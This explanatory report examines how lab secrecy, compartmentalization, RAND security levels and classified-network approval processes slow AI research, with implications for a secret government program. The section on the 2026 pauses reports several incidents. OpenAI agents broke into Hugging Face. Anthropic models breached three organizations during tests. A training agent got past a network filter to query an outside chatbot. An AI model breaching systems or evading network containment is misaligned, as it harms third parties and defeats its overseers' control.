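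Google DeepMind restricted papers as well as models. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that the lab had made it harder to publish research. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to details reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the lab releasing the transformer papers today. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

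DeepMind's embargo would slow outsiders much less than the six-month delay in the earlier worked example, because it covers only some of one lab's papers. But a method that a lab never publishes could slow them more.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure transparency across the industry by scoring companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

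These figures probably exaggerate the change. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. The 2024 average was also unusually high, because companies had begun submitting their own reports and disclosed new information in them. Companies that submit reports score considerably higher, and in 2025 Wan and colleagues had to compile the information for six of the 13 companies, including Mistral. Better evidence comes from companies that stopped disclosing a particular fact. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and compute are now among the subjects companies disclose least about.

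Other sources also point to less disclosure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without training code. Many open-weight developers also disclose less than they used to. Models with disclosed training data fell from more than 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

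The evidence from academic conferences is less clear. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author at five AI conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024. The decline began before the GPT-4 report, and the share could have fallen simply because academics were publishing more. Stanford HAI reports that total AI publications kept growing. A secret program therefore still has plenty of published research to read, but less of it comes from the people who train the strongest models.

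### What the labs still publish

Labs still publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose such tests, but often in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't always tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A rival can learn from these documents what a model can do, but little about how to build one.

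Safety research is more open. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said his company had published all its work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that others could benefit. He added that the work had no commercial value for about four years. He had earlier told the Dwarkesh Podcast that if interpretability turned out to improve capabilities, Anthropic might not talk about it. So a secret program probably can't count on the labs to publish safety research that would also make the program's own models stronger.

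Labs also announce results without explaining how they got them. In 2025 OpenAI reported that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company did not plan to release the model for months. Other researchers learned that this was possible but had neither the model nor a full account of its training.

### Secrecy between colleagues

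OpenAI also limited employees to projects they had specific permission to access, a practice called "information tenting", according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. While OpenAI was developing o1, team members could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that this rule applied to conversations in shared office space. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company tightened security faster after DeepSeek released its rival model in January 2025.

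OpenAI's rules apparently caused some delay. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, and Maginative says some staff found the restrictions almost impossible to work with. Both accounts seem to come from the same Financial Times article, so they don't independently confirm each other, and neither says how long the delays were.

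Even if tenting slowed the o1 team, OpenAI still released its reasoning model four months before DeepSeek released its own. Members of the team could talk to one another, much like the scientists at Los Alamos. Tenting may have done more to slow OpenAI employees outside the tent, who could not use the new method in their own work until someone told them about it.

When Claude 2 was Anthropic's newest model, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company had discovered "compute multipliers", changes to a model's design that make training more efficient, and shared each one only with people who needed to know. Very few employees could therefore leak all of them. He compared this to how intelligence agencies work, and argued that a company of a thousand people in which everyone knows every secret is certain to have a leaker and a spy. He later told the Council on Foreign Relations that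 some of these secrets were worth $100 million and took up only a few lines of code.

He was explaining how the policy helped security and did not say how much it slowed research. Suppose a lab has ten secrets that each make training 1.2 times as efficient, and the gains multiply. Someone who leaks all ten gives a rival a 6.2-fold gain, but someone who knows only three can give away at most a 1.7-fold gain.

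In practice, gains often overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they combined several improvements. A researcher who knows only three of the ten secrets can't tell whether her next idea will duplicate one of the other seven. If it does, and the lab lets her test it with the full training code, she will find that it adds nothing, but only after spending the time and compute. If she had known all ten secrets, she might have picked a better idea.

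### Recruitment at Apple and Google DeepMind

Apple was once the standard example of a company whose secrecy hurt its AI research. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that Apple's researchers stayed out of the academic community, and that this made it harder for Apple to recruit. In December 2016 Ruslan Salakhutdinov, its new director of AI research, announced that Apple's researchers could publish. Apple's first paper appeared that month and won a prize at a leading computer vision conference the next year. Apple later hired prominent researchers from Google, including John Giannandrea in 2018 and Ian Goodfellow in 2019.

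Permission to publish probably made Apple more attractive to the researchers it hired, though they may also have come for the pay or the position. It did not make Apple a frontier lab. The company postponed a major upgrade of its assistant, Siri, in 2025, and announced with Google in January 2026 that Apple's next generation of models would build on Google's Gemini. Apple's history therefore somewhat supports the claim that secrecy makes hiring harder, but it provides little evidence of how much faster an open lab works.

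Google DeepMind appears to be the opposite case, a lab that became more secretive and then lost staff. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers and engineers. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules.

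Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their main training methods, yet in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. People who left DeepMind for either company were probably not looking for the freedom to publish. Current and former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, shares in companies that were not yet public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the race. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. Publication rules may matter more to those who left to found their own companies, but the figures don't break down departures by reason.

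Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize AI coding, not on secrecy.

The difference between Apple's experience and Anthropic's may be due to what other employers offered. In 2015 a researcher who turned Apple down could go to Google or Facebook and publish freely. Today the best-paid alternatives are secretive too, so a lab loses fewer recruits by restricting publication. A government program would also benefit, at least among candidates who can get a clearance and will accept the salary.

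### Progress continued, but so did spending

AI progress did not slow after the labs stopped publishing their methods, though it might have if secrecy seriously hindered research. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capability index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, almost twice the earlier rate. A later estimate, for the two years to September 2026, is about 14 points a year.

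The labs' resources were growing fast as they became more secretive, so their progress doesn't show that secrecy has little effect on the pace of research. The compute behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and the largest training runs have grown faster still. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that companies' spending on models was rising about tenfold a year. The number of researchers and engineers has roughly doubled each year at OpenAI and grown about 2.5-fold at Anthropic, according to figures in Nolan's article. With that many more people and processors, research could speed up even if secrecy made each person less productive.

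Ho and colleagues' formula for capability can show how large a loss these trends could hide. They estimate that better algorithms and data add 0.297 a year to a model's capability score. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds another 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27, for a total of about 0.57.

If secrecy reduced the first part by a quarter, that part would have been about 0.40 without secrecy, and the total would have been 0.67. Progress would then have been about 17 percent faster, and Epoch AI's index would have risen by about 17 points a year instead of 14 or 15. Losing a quarter of all algorithmic progress would be a large effect, but nobody could detect it in the index, because there is no open version of the industry to compare with.

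The quarter is only an assumption, and the true loss could be close to zero. The trend rules out the most extreme view, that research nearly stops once the leading groups stop publishing, but it doesn't show whether the loss is small or moderate.

### How unpublished knowledge spreads

The labs are also less isolated from one another than their publication rules suggest, because staff move between them. Nolan reports that of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, left for OpenAI. Within a day of his departure, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, left for Anthropic.

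Employees who leave for a rival can't legally take confidential documents, but they remember which approaches failed and know how to keep a large training run going. Their new employer can benefit from this tacit knowledge without asking for any trade secrets. Shared suppliers may have a similar effect. A company that builds practice environments for two labs can learn from each what kinds of tasks are worth training on and use that knowledge in its work for the other, even if it never passes on a document.

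Competitors can also learn from a lab's products. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had followed OpenAI's reasoning models with innovations of its own, all within about six months. Another way to learn from a lab's models is to distill them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this without permission, but Quartz notes that the three companies have not released evidence of how much Chinese progress distillation explains.

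The companies made this progress while withholding their papers, but they kept hiring each other's staff and studying each other's products, so their progress does not show how well a lab would do if it were fully cut off.

### Models that only employees can use

A lab can delay releasing its products to keep some knowledge from spreading through them. Acharya and Delaney argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that companies increasingly have internal models well ahead of anything the public can use, and that these models are becoming capable of AI research. They cite the mathematics model OpenAI held back. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* describes a partial delay, in which Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos, to only a handful of trusted organizations in April 2026 because it was so good at exposing security weaknesses.

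This kind of secrecy can speed up a lab relative to everyone else, because its employees work with the best model available while rivals and government programs use older ones. A secret program could therefore fall behind, as in the earlier example of research with an older model, even if the government bought every public model on its release day. Acharya and Delaney do not measure how far ahead internal models are, and the lead probably varies widely between releases.

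A lab also gets less feedback on a model it hasn't released. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". Customers find failures, as well as uses that the developers never thought of. A lab that keeps a model to itself gets this information later, so it has both commercial and scientific reasons not to delay release too long.

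### What this means for a secret government program

When companies publish less, a secret program and its commercial rivals both have less research to read. The companies also lose some of the outside criticism and follow-on work that used to make openness an advantage. The secret program therefore slows down, but its position relative to those rivals could improve or worsen.

Suppose a commercial lab and a secret program each produce 20 useful results a year, and other companies and universities publish another 80. The lab can use all 80. The secret program can use only three quarters of those results, because some software is slow to cross the air gap and its staff can't easily ask the authors for help. Now suppose the other companies stop publishing 60 of the 80.

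| Situation | Results the lab can use | Results the secret program can use | Secret program's share of the lab's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others publish all 80 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Others publish 20, and nothing else gets out | 40 | 35 | 88% |
| Others publish 20, and another 30 reach the lab informally | 70 | 35 | 50% |

In both cases where the others withhold results, the secret program has less than half as many results to work with as before. If the withheld results stay secret, the program still gains on the commercial lab. If half of them reach the lab through new employees, suppliers and products, the program falls much further behind. To get back to 80 percent, it would have to pick up 21 of the 30 results that reach the lab. The example treats all results as equally valuable and assumes that neither side produces less when it has less to build on, so only the direction of the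 changes is meaningful.

Researchers often move between companies, so the third row looks closer to the truth than the second. But a government can still study public products, adapt an open-weight model that lags the best closed ones by some months, and hire people who have worked at a frontier lab. It could also pay a lab to do the secret work, which would give the project access to the lab's unpublished methods.

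### How a lab's secrecy differs from classification

A lab can hire a researcher from a rival as soon as she is free to leave, and managers can add her to a secret project when they think she would be useful. A government program may have to wait months for her clearance, and foreign citizens are normally ineligible. Labs can also compensate people for not publishing. Nolan mentions share packages that could make early employees billionaires, which no government can match. Fortune also reports that DeepMind employees revolted over the lab's defense work, so some researchers would refuse such work for reasons unrelated to secrecy or money.

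The technical restrictions at labs and in government look more alike. City AM reports that OpenAI developed sensitive projects, including o1, in isolated offline environments. If that is accurate, a team can do leading research on a network with something like an air gap. But OpenAI controls the rules on both sides of the gap, so if a team urgently needs a new software library, someone in the company can approve the connection without going through an outside accreditation office. The company can also give the isolated team its newest internal model, while a government usually has to obtain one from a supplier first.

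Commercial secrets also tend to expire sooner than classified ones. DeepMind's embargo lasted six months, and a lab can drop a rule whenever its managers decide it does more harm than good. Under the 2009 executive order, officials who can't set an earlier declassification date must normally classify information for ten years, or up to 25 if it is especially sensitive. They may declassify it sooner, but the researchers who would benefit rarely make that decision.

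The difference in feedback between commercial labs and classified programs may be the hardest to remove. A commercial lab that keeps its training method secret loses outside review of the method, but it can still let millions of people use the model and find its failures. If a program also classifies the model, only cleared users can test it. They may number in the thousands, and they may be unable to describe a failure to the developers if the task is in another compartment.

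## Expert estimates of what strict security costs an AI developer

The security rules that labs have adopted for commercial reasons are much too weak to keep out a leading state's spies. No frontier lab is known to have worked under strong enough security, so the evidence about its effects is mostly specialists' predictions. They largely agree that it would slow research, but nobody has measured by how much.

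### RAND's expert study

The most detailed source is RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists for it, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. Before the workshop, participants rated how feasible different kinds of theft were and how well specific protections would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to see where a proposed level of security was too weak or too strong. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

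The ratings covered threats and protections, not the speed of research. The panel also leaned heavily toward security. RAND lists four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human spying, but only one in AI research. The panel was therefore better placed to judge what a lab would have to forbid than how much less its researchers would get done.

Each of RAND's five levels matches an attacker of a certain strength, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

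| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the added restrictions | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Monitoring of key devices | Minimal |
| 2 | Lone professionals with up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Minimal |
| 3 | Crime groups with up to $1 million, or disloyal employees | Formal compartments, each with its own nondisclosure agreement; no personal devices | Noticeable |
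| 4 | A leading state's standard operations, up to $10 million | Air-gapped production systems; no Wi-Fi in secure buildings; approval for foreign travel; review of publications | Reshapes the organization |
| 5 | A leading state's top priorities, up to $1 billion | No remote work; cleared staff only; one top compartment per person; possibly housing on site | Reshapes the organization |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice. Level 3 begins to interfere with daily work, though security-conscious defense contractors already follow similar rules. At levels 4 and 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate".

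Some of these rules affect the research cycle directly. At level 4, developers working with sensitive insights may not use AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor, though a frontier lab could run its own assistant on its own machines. Level 4 also bars anyone from opening the most sensitive material alone. At level 5, an engineer whose training run fails at night can't fix it from home. RAND expects no exceptions to such rules, even when systems are down. The limit of one top compartment per person may be the hardest to work under, because AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

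Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no figure for lost speed in either their chapter on the five security levels or their appendix on compartments. They decline to judge whether the protection is worth the trouble, since that depends on the insight being protected and the attacker. They warn that secure buildings and staff vetting for level 5 can take years, but this need not slow research, because a developer can keep working under weaker rules until the stronger ones are ready.

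### One request at each level

RAND's appendix on compartments describes how a fictional AI company would handle the same request at different levels of security. Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data, wants to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. With almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, she opens the other team's files on a better-protected system.

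From level 2 on, she no longer sees the recipe. Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, the compartments have code names, and the owner of the recipe's compartment must authorize the transfer. A researcher inside that compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. Software logs the exchange and raises an alert because the two compartments have never shared anything.

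At level 4, two people must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and any document Dr. Chen writes from the summary inherits the summary's restrictions. At level 5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Her question goes through administrators who are not cleared for its technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it by hand on a storage device.

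RAND gives no waiting times for these steps. Suppose Dr. Chen needs four exchanges to settle her question. With the files open, she might settle it in an afternoon, but if each exchange takes three working days, she would need more than two weeks. A team that needs such an answer twice a year would hardly notice the delay, but one that needs an answer every week would have to start guessing the answers.

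The summary could do more damage than the wait, because its author answers the question Dr. Chen asked and neither of them can tell whether it was the right question. Szilard made the same complaint about the narrow questions put to scientists on the Manhattan Project.

### Where the experts disagreed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts broadly agreed that protecting insights requires compartments and that insiders are a primary risk. The experts were more divided over physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielded buildings. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

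Measures that would hurt productivity or collaboration were the most controversial. The experts mainly disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. Even those who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be expensive. This makes the direction of the effect fairly credible, since they have little reason to exaggerate the cost.

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading labs, for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They also expect strict vetting and monitoring to slow development, most of all inside the labs, though they want any national AI project to be very secure. They think falling behind China because of needless security rules would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft. They propose that companies build tools to make secure work less awkward, possibly with government subsidies.

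Strict security could also slow a lab by driving people away. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Harris and Harris concede that remote sites would deter some researchers, but suspect that many of the best would come anyway because they see the work as a calling.

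Sella Nevo, one of Brass-Gershovich's co-authors, told AI Frontiers that level 5 would not require a whole organization to work in a secure facility. Most staff don't need direct access to the full model's weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. This reasoning works well for weights, which a lab can secure on a few servers, but less well for insights, since the RAND study that Nevo later co-wrote concludes that protecting them takes broader restrictions on daily work.

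A lab could avoid much of the friction by guarding its weights strictly and its methods loosely. RAND gives level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights as a combination a developer might reasonably choose. But this would mostly fail to keep the lab's research secret from a capable state.

### The AI 2027 scenario

Compartments would slow research much less if a lab no longer needed most of its researchers. That happens in AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how security at the leading American company would develop in that scenario. He counts employees as having access to key insights if they are allowed to see more than a tenth of the most useful secret information from the past month. About 2,000 people have such access through 2026. The number falls to 200 during 2027 and to about 100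 by the end of that year.

A smaller group is safer because it is likely to contain fewer spies. Dean assumes that 0.5 percent of employees with access leak secrets, a share he considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, and that the share peaks at 1 percent in 2026. At those rates, a group of 2,000 would include 10 to 20 people leaking secrets, and a group of 100 would include at most one.

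The forecast is part of a story and depends on several of the story's events. In it, China steals the leading American model's weights in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and starts helping with security. AI systems do more and more of the research, and later much of the surveillance of staff.

How much a developer loses through secrecy depends mostly on how far its research is automated. In the scenario, the company's best model speeds up research a thousandfold by December 2027, so managers can cut off nine in ten of the people with access and lose little. If people still did most of the research, the same cut would leave 1,800 of them without the newest results or without a job. Dean's discussion of security levels includes no estimate of that loss, presumably because the loss is so small in the scenario.

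Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. The respondents expected a company to need government help to reach level 5, and many thought it would take more than six months even if the government made it a top priority. Their answers don't cover how well researchers would work under that protection.

### Aschenbrenner's case for slower work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American labs should accept slower research in return for security. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone loses ground to its competitors, but if every American lab accepts it, the country advances at 90 percent of its former speed and keeps the results. Aschenbrenner thinks this is clearly better than advancing at full speed and having everything stolen immediately. Nevo agrees in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that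 a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals don't follow.

Aschenbrenner uses the 10 percent figure as an example and does not derive it from any lab's experience. He calls for all research staff to work in SCIFs, for rigid separation of information, and for controls such as requiring several people to approve any code before it runs. These measures resemble RAND's level 5, and reorganizing a lab that thoroughly could easily slow it by more than 10 percent.

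His comparison also leaves out a rival's own research. Suppose American labs make 12 months' worth of progress a year without strict security, and China would make 9 months' worth without stealing anything. If China steals everything, the American lead does not grow. With perfect security and a 10 percent slowdown, American labs make 10.8 months' worth of progress a year, and their lead grows by 1.8 months. At a 25 percent slowdown the lead stops growing, and at any larger slowdown it shrinks.

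Strict security also helps less if theft is incomplete. If thieves took only half of the American advantage, the lead would grow by 1.5 months a year without any new restrictions, and strict security that slowed research by 10 percent would add only 0.3 months to that. Aschenbrenner would dispute the 9 months, because he expected American labs to pull years ahead if they could keep their secrets. His argument is strong if he is right about that and the slowdown is small.

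He also argues that labs should tighten security early, because the government will eventually demand it and a sudden crackdown would slow research much more. Buildings and vetting have long lead times, according to RAND, which is a reason to start on them early. But the lead times don't justify making researchers work under level 5 rules before the threat requires it, since research would be somewhat slower for each extra year under those rules.

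### Security without lost productivity

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, wants to prepare now and impose the restrictions only when necessary. Its mission, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is to give American labs the option of activating level 5 within three to six months of deciding to. It wants labs to remain productive and competitive as they do so. Nevo supports this approach and argues that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That seems right, but a lab would still have to work under the restrictions once it activated them.

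Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. It limits the strictest controls to "weight enclaves", small sections of a larger air-gapped network. Training and other work that needs direct access to the most sensitive models takes place in the enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run. AI systems can run research experiments in the rest of the network, and staff can connect from approved offices in other cities over encrypted links.

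The best evidence that level 5 would reduce productivity comes from the draft itself. It requires each enclave to fit inside one facility, and any transfer too large for the enclave's deliberately narrow outgoing connection must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training a model across several distant sites may therefore be infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites could exchange training updates once a day by carrying storage devices between them. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping all its processors at one site, but that site would have to be very large.

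Even outside the enclaves, every computer on the network, and every place where staff can use it, must be inside a secure zone. Only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter a secure zone without an escort, so even a researcher who never touches the weights seems to need that level of vetting or an escort. External data must also go through automated screening and human review before anyone can use it.

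Thiergart and colleagues list what they don't know, including whether private vetting can be good enough without the government. Their document is version 0.1, and later versions may reduce the burden. MATS, a research training program where Thiergart is a mentor, reports that her team is now building mock level 5 data centers with frontier labs. Timing researchers on the same task inside and outside such a prototype could provide the missing measurement of how much the security slows them down.

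### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer and fall of 2026, protective measures stopped some work at two leading labs for known periods. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Both companies then held back some of their reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error.

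| Developer | Work that stopped | Date | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training to prepare its latest models for release | Announced August 18 | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | On hold until August 28 | At least ten days after the announcement |
| Anthropic | RL in higher-risk practice environments | Announced August 31 | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Announced by September 25 | Until it has more safeguards |

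The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) linked the September pause to an agent in a training run that got past a network filter on September 20 and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

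Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, but OpenAI did not necessarily lose 4 percent of a year's research. Only certain kinds of work stopped in August, and staff could presumably turn to something else. The loss also depends on whether the paused training was holding up all later work.

More importantly, the labs paused to limit what their models could reach, not to keep their research secret. A lab could contain a model perfectly and still publish every detail of its training. The August pauses also ended, whereas a compartment causes delays for as long as it exists. The pauses show that labs will accept weeks of delay for protection, but not how much classification or compartmentalization slows research.

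Thiergart and colleagues expect defenses against misbehaving models to overlap substantially with defenses against foreign states. For example, OpenAI's agent could not have queried a chatbot from a training network with no outside connection. An air gap could therefore slow a lab's work but also save it some time if the lab would otherwise have to stop and improve its containment.

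## AI work on classified government networks

US defense and intelligence agencies already run AI on closed networks, under rules much like those that security experts propose for labs. The public record of this work mostly covers buying commercial models and getting permission to use them, so we can learn much more from it about how quickly a secret program could get its tools than about how quickly it would invent something new.

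### Getting a model onto a closed network

The Pentagon sorts its computing environments by Impact Level, a scale unrelated to RAND's security levels. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes Impact Level 5 as the highest for sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers information up to Secret, according to *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (Federal News Network, 2026). Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

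Suppose a team on a Secret network wants a new language model and a software library to run it. Once there is a contract, an official must grant an authority to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the risk of running the system. The team documents how the system works, and assessors check its protections. Staff then scan the files for malicious code and carry them across the air gap on a storage device or send them through a one-way connection. They install everything on accredited machines, test it again and open it to users. The team may have to return to an earlier step when a new version comes out.

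Moving a software library onto a classified network may be harder than moving a model. A model's weights arrive as one set of files, but a library often depends on dozens of other packages, and a single missing package means another transfer. This affects research teams more than offices that only want a chatbot, because research teams change their software far more often.

Approval seems to take the longest. FedTech (2025) cites a working group's estimate that a first authorization to operate takes six months to three years, and that the delay can add more than $1.5 million per system to operating costs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said approval can take two years, so models are outdated before they reach users, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Neither figure is an average, and the working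 group's estimate covers software in general. *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken. Here's how to fix it* (Hunt, 2025) describes the process as well intentioned but outdated. *Outpaced*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, finds that the first half of the process takes the most time, and that more than a decade of reforms has hardly touched it.

Installation is also slow if the machines have not been built yet. McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that Microsoft spent 18 months developing an isolated GPT-4 service for intelligence agencies, which included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. The closest figure for testing time comes from an unclassified platform, which added ChatGPT only after "months of security testing" (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). There seems to be no public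 figure for how long the transfer itself takes.

In a January 2026 memorandum, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). He listed authorizations to operate (ATOs) among the "blockers" to remove, and asked for a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. He also wanted agencies to accept one another's approvals quickly. The department is now testing AI agents that could complete some of the approval paperwork.

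### From public release to classified use

The table lists the better-known cases. Fortune (2024) reported the launch of Microsoft's service on May 7, 2024. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the deal that brought Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) covers the most recent deployments, and *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (DefenseScoop, 2026) covers the eight company agreements.

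| Model | Public release | Arrival on a government network | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in Microsoft's isolated service | March 2023 | May 2024, top secret | Almost 14 months |
| Claude, through Palantir and Amazon Web Services | Version not stated | 2024 deal, classified | Unknown |
| Claude Gov | None, since only government customers can use it | 2025, classified | Does not apply |
| Models from eight companies | Versions not stated | Agreements announced May 1, 2026, secret and above | Unknown |
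| Newer ChatGPT and Grok models on Maven, a military data and targeting system | Versions not stated | By September 2026, classified | Unknown |
| For comparison, ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Officials promised it "soon" in December 2025 | August 31, 2026, unclassified | Almost 9 months after the promise |

Only the GPT-4 case gives a usable delay, and even that one is hard to interpret. If Microsoft's 18 months of work ended with the launch, the company started around November 2022, before GPT-4 was public, so the project took longer than the 14-month delay. But much of that time presumably went into building the service, which Microsoft would not have to do again for the next model.

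The May 2026 agreements don't show how long the delay is either. Breaking Defense reported that the eight companies' AI was now approved for the classified networks, while the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says only that the companies will provide resources to deploy it. Neither gives a date when anyone could use a particular model, so outsiders can't check whether the department meets its 30-day target.

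Secrecy probably isn't the main cause of these delays, because GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform, had similar ones. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that other companies' models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later. OpenAI had expected to launch in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). Contract talks may explain some of the wait. Hegseth wanted GenAI.mil to cover every classification level. In the summer of 2026, Stanley was still looking forward to that, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

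The government can also lose a model over a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. About six months later, roughly 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models. The move took months even though the classified networks already existed. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Vincent and other reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind.

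These delays show how long purchasing and approval take, and are only indirect evidence of how fast research moves. They might barely affect a classified research team that has its own models. A team that depends on commercial models to write code or analyze experiments would lose time in proportion to how much better the newest model is than the one it has.

One official told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude. This is one person's impression, and it concerns GenAI.mil, so classification did not cause the difference. The official blamed missing features, such as a way for other software to call the model, and said it was impossible to build agents. But the War Department had announced in May that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so the official may have meant agents that can work inside email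 and other programs.

### Clearances

A contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. For a Secret clearance, the same stages take 21, 59 and 117 days. Even if the investigation took no time, a Top Secret applicant would still wait almost five months.

Official figures differ on whether the wait for a clearance is getting shorter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances trended longer from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows investigations for these clearances falling from 157 days to 60. Both can be right because the council's figure covers only part of the process and a later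 period. The improvement may not last, since the backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June.

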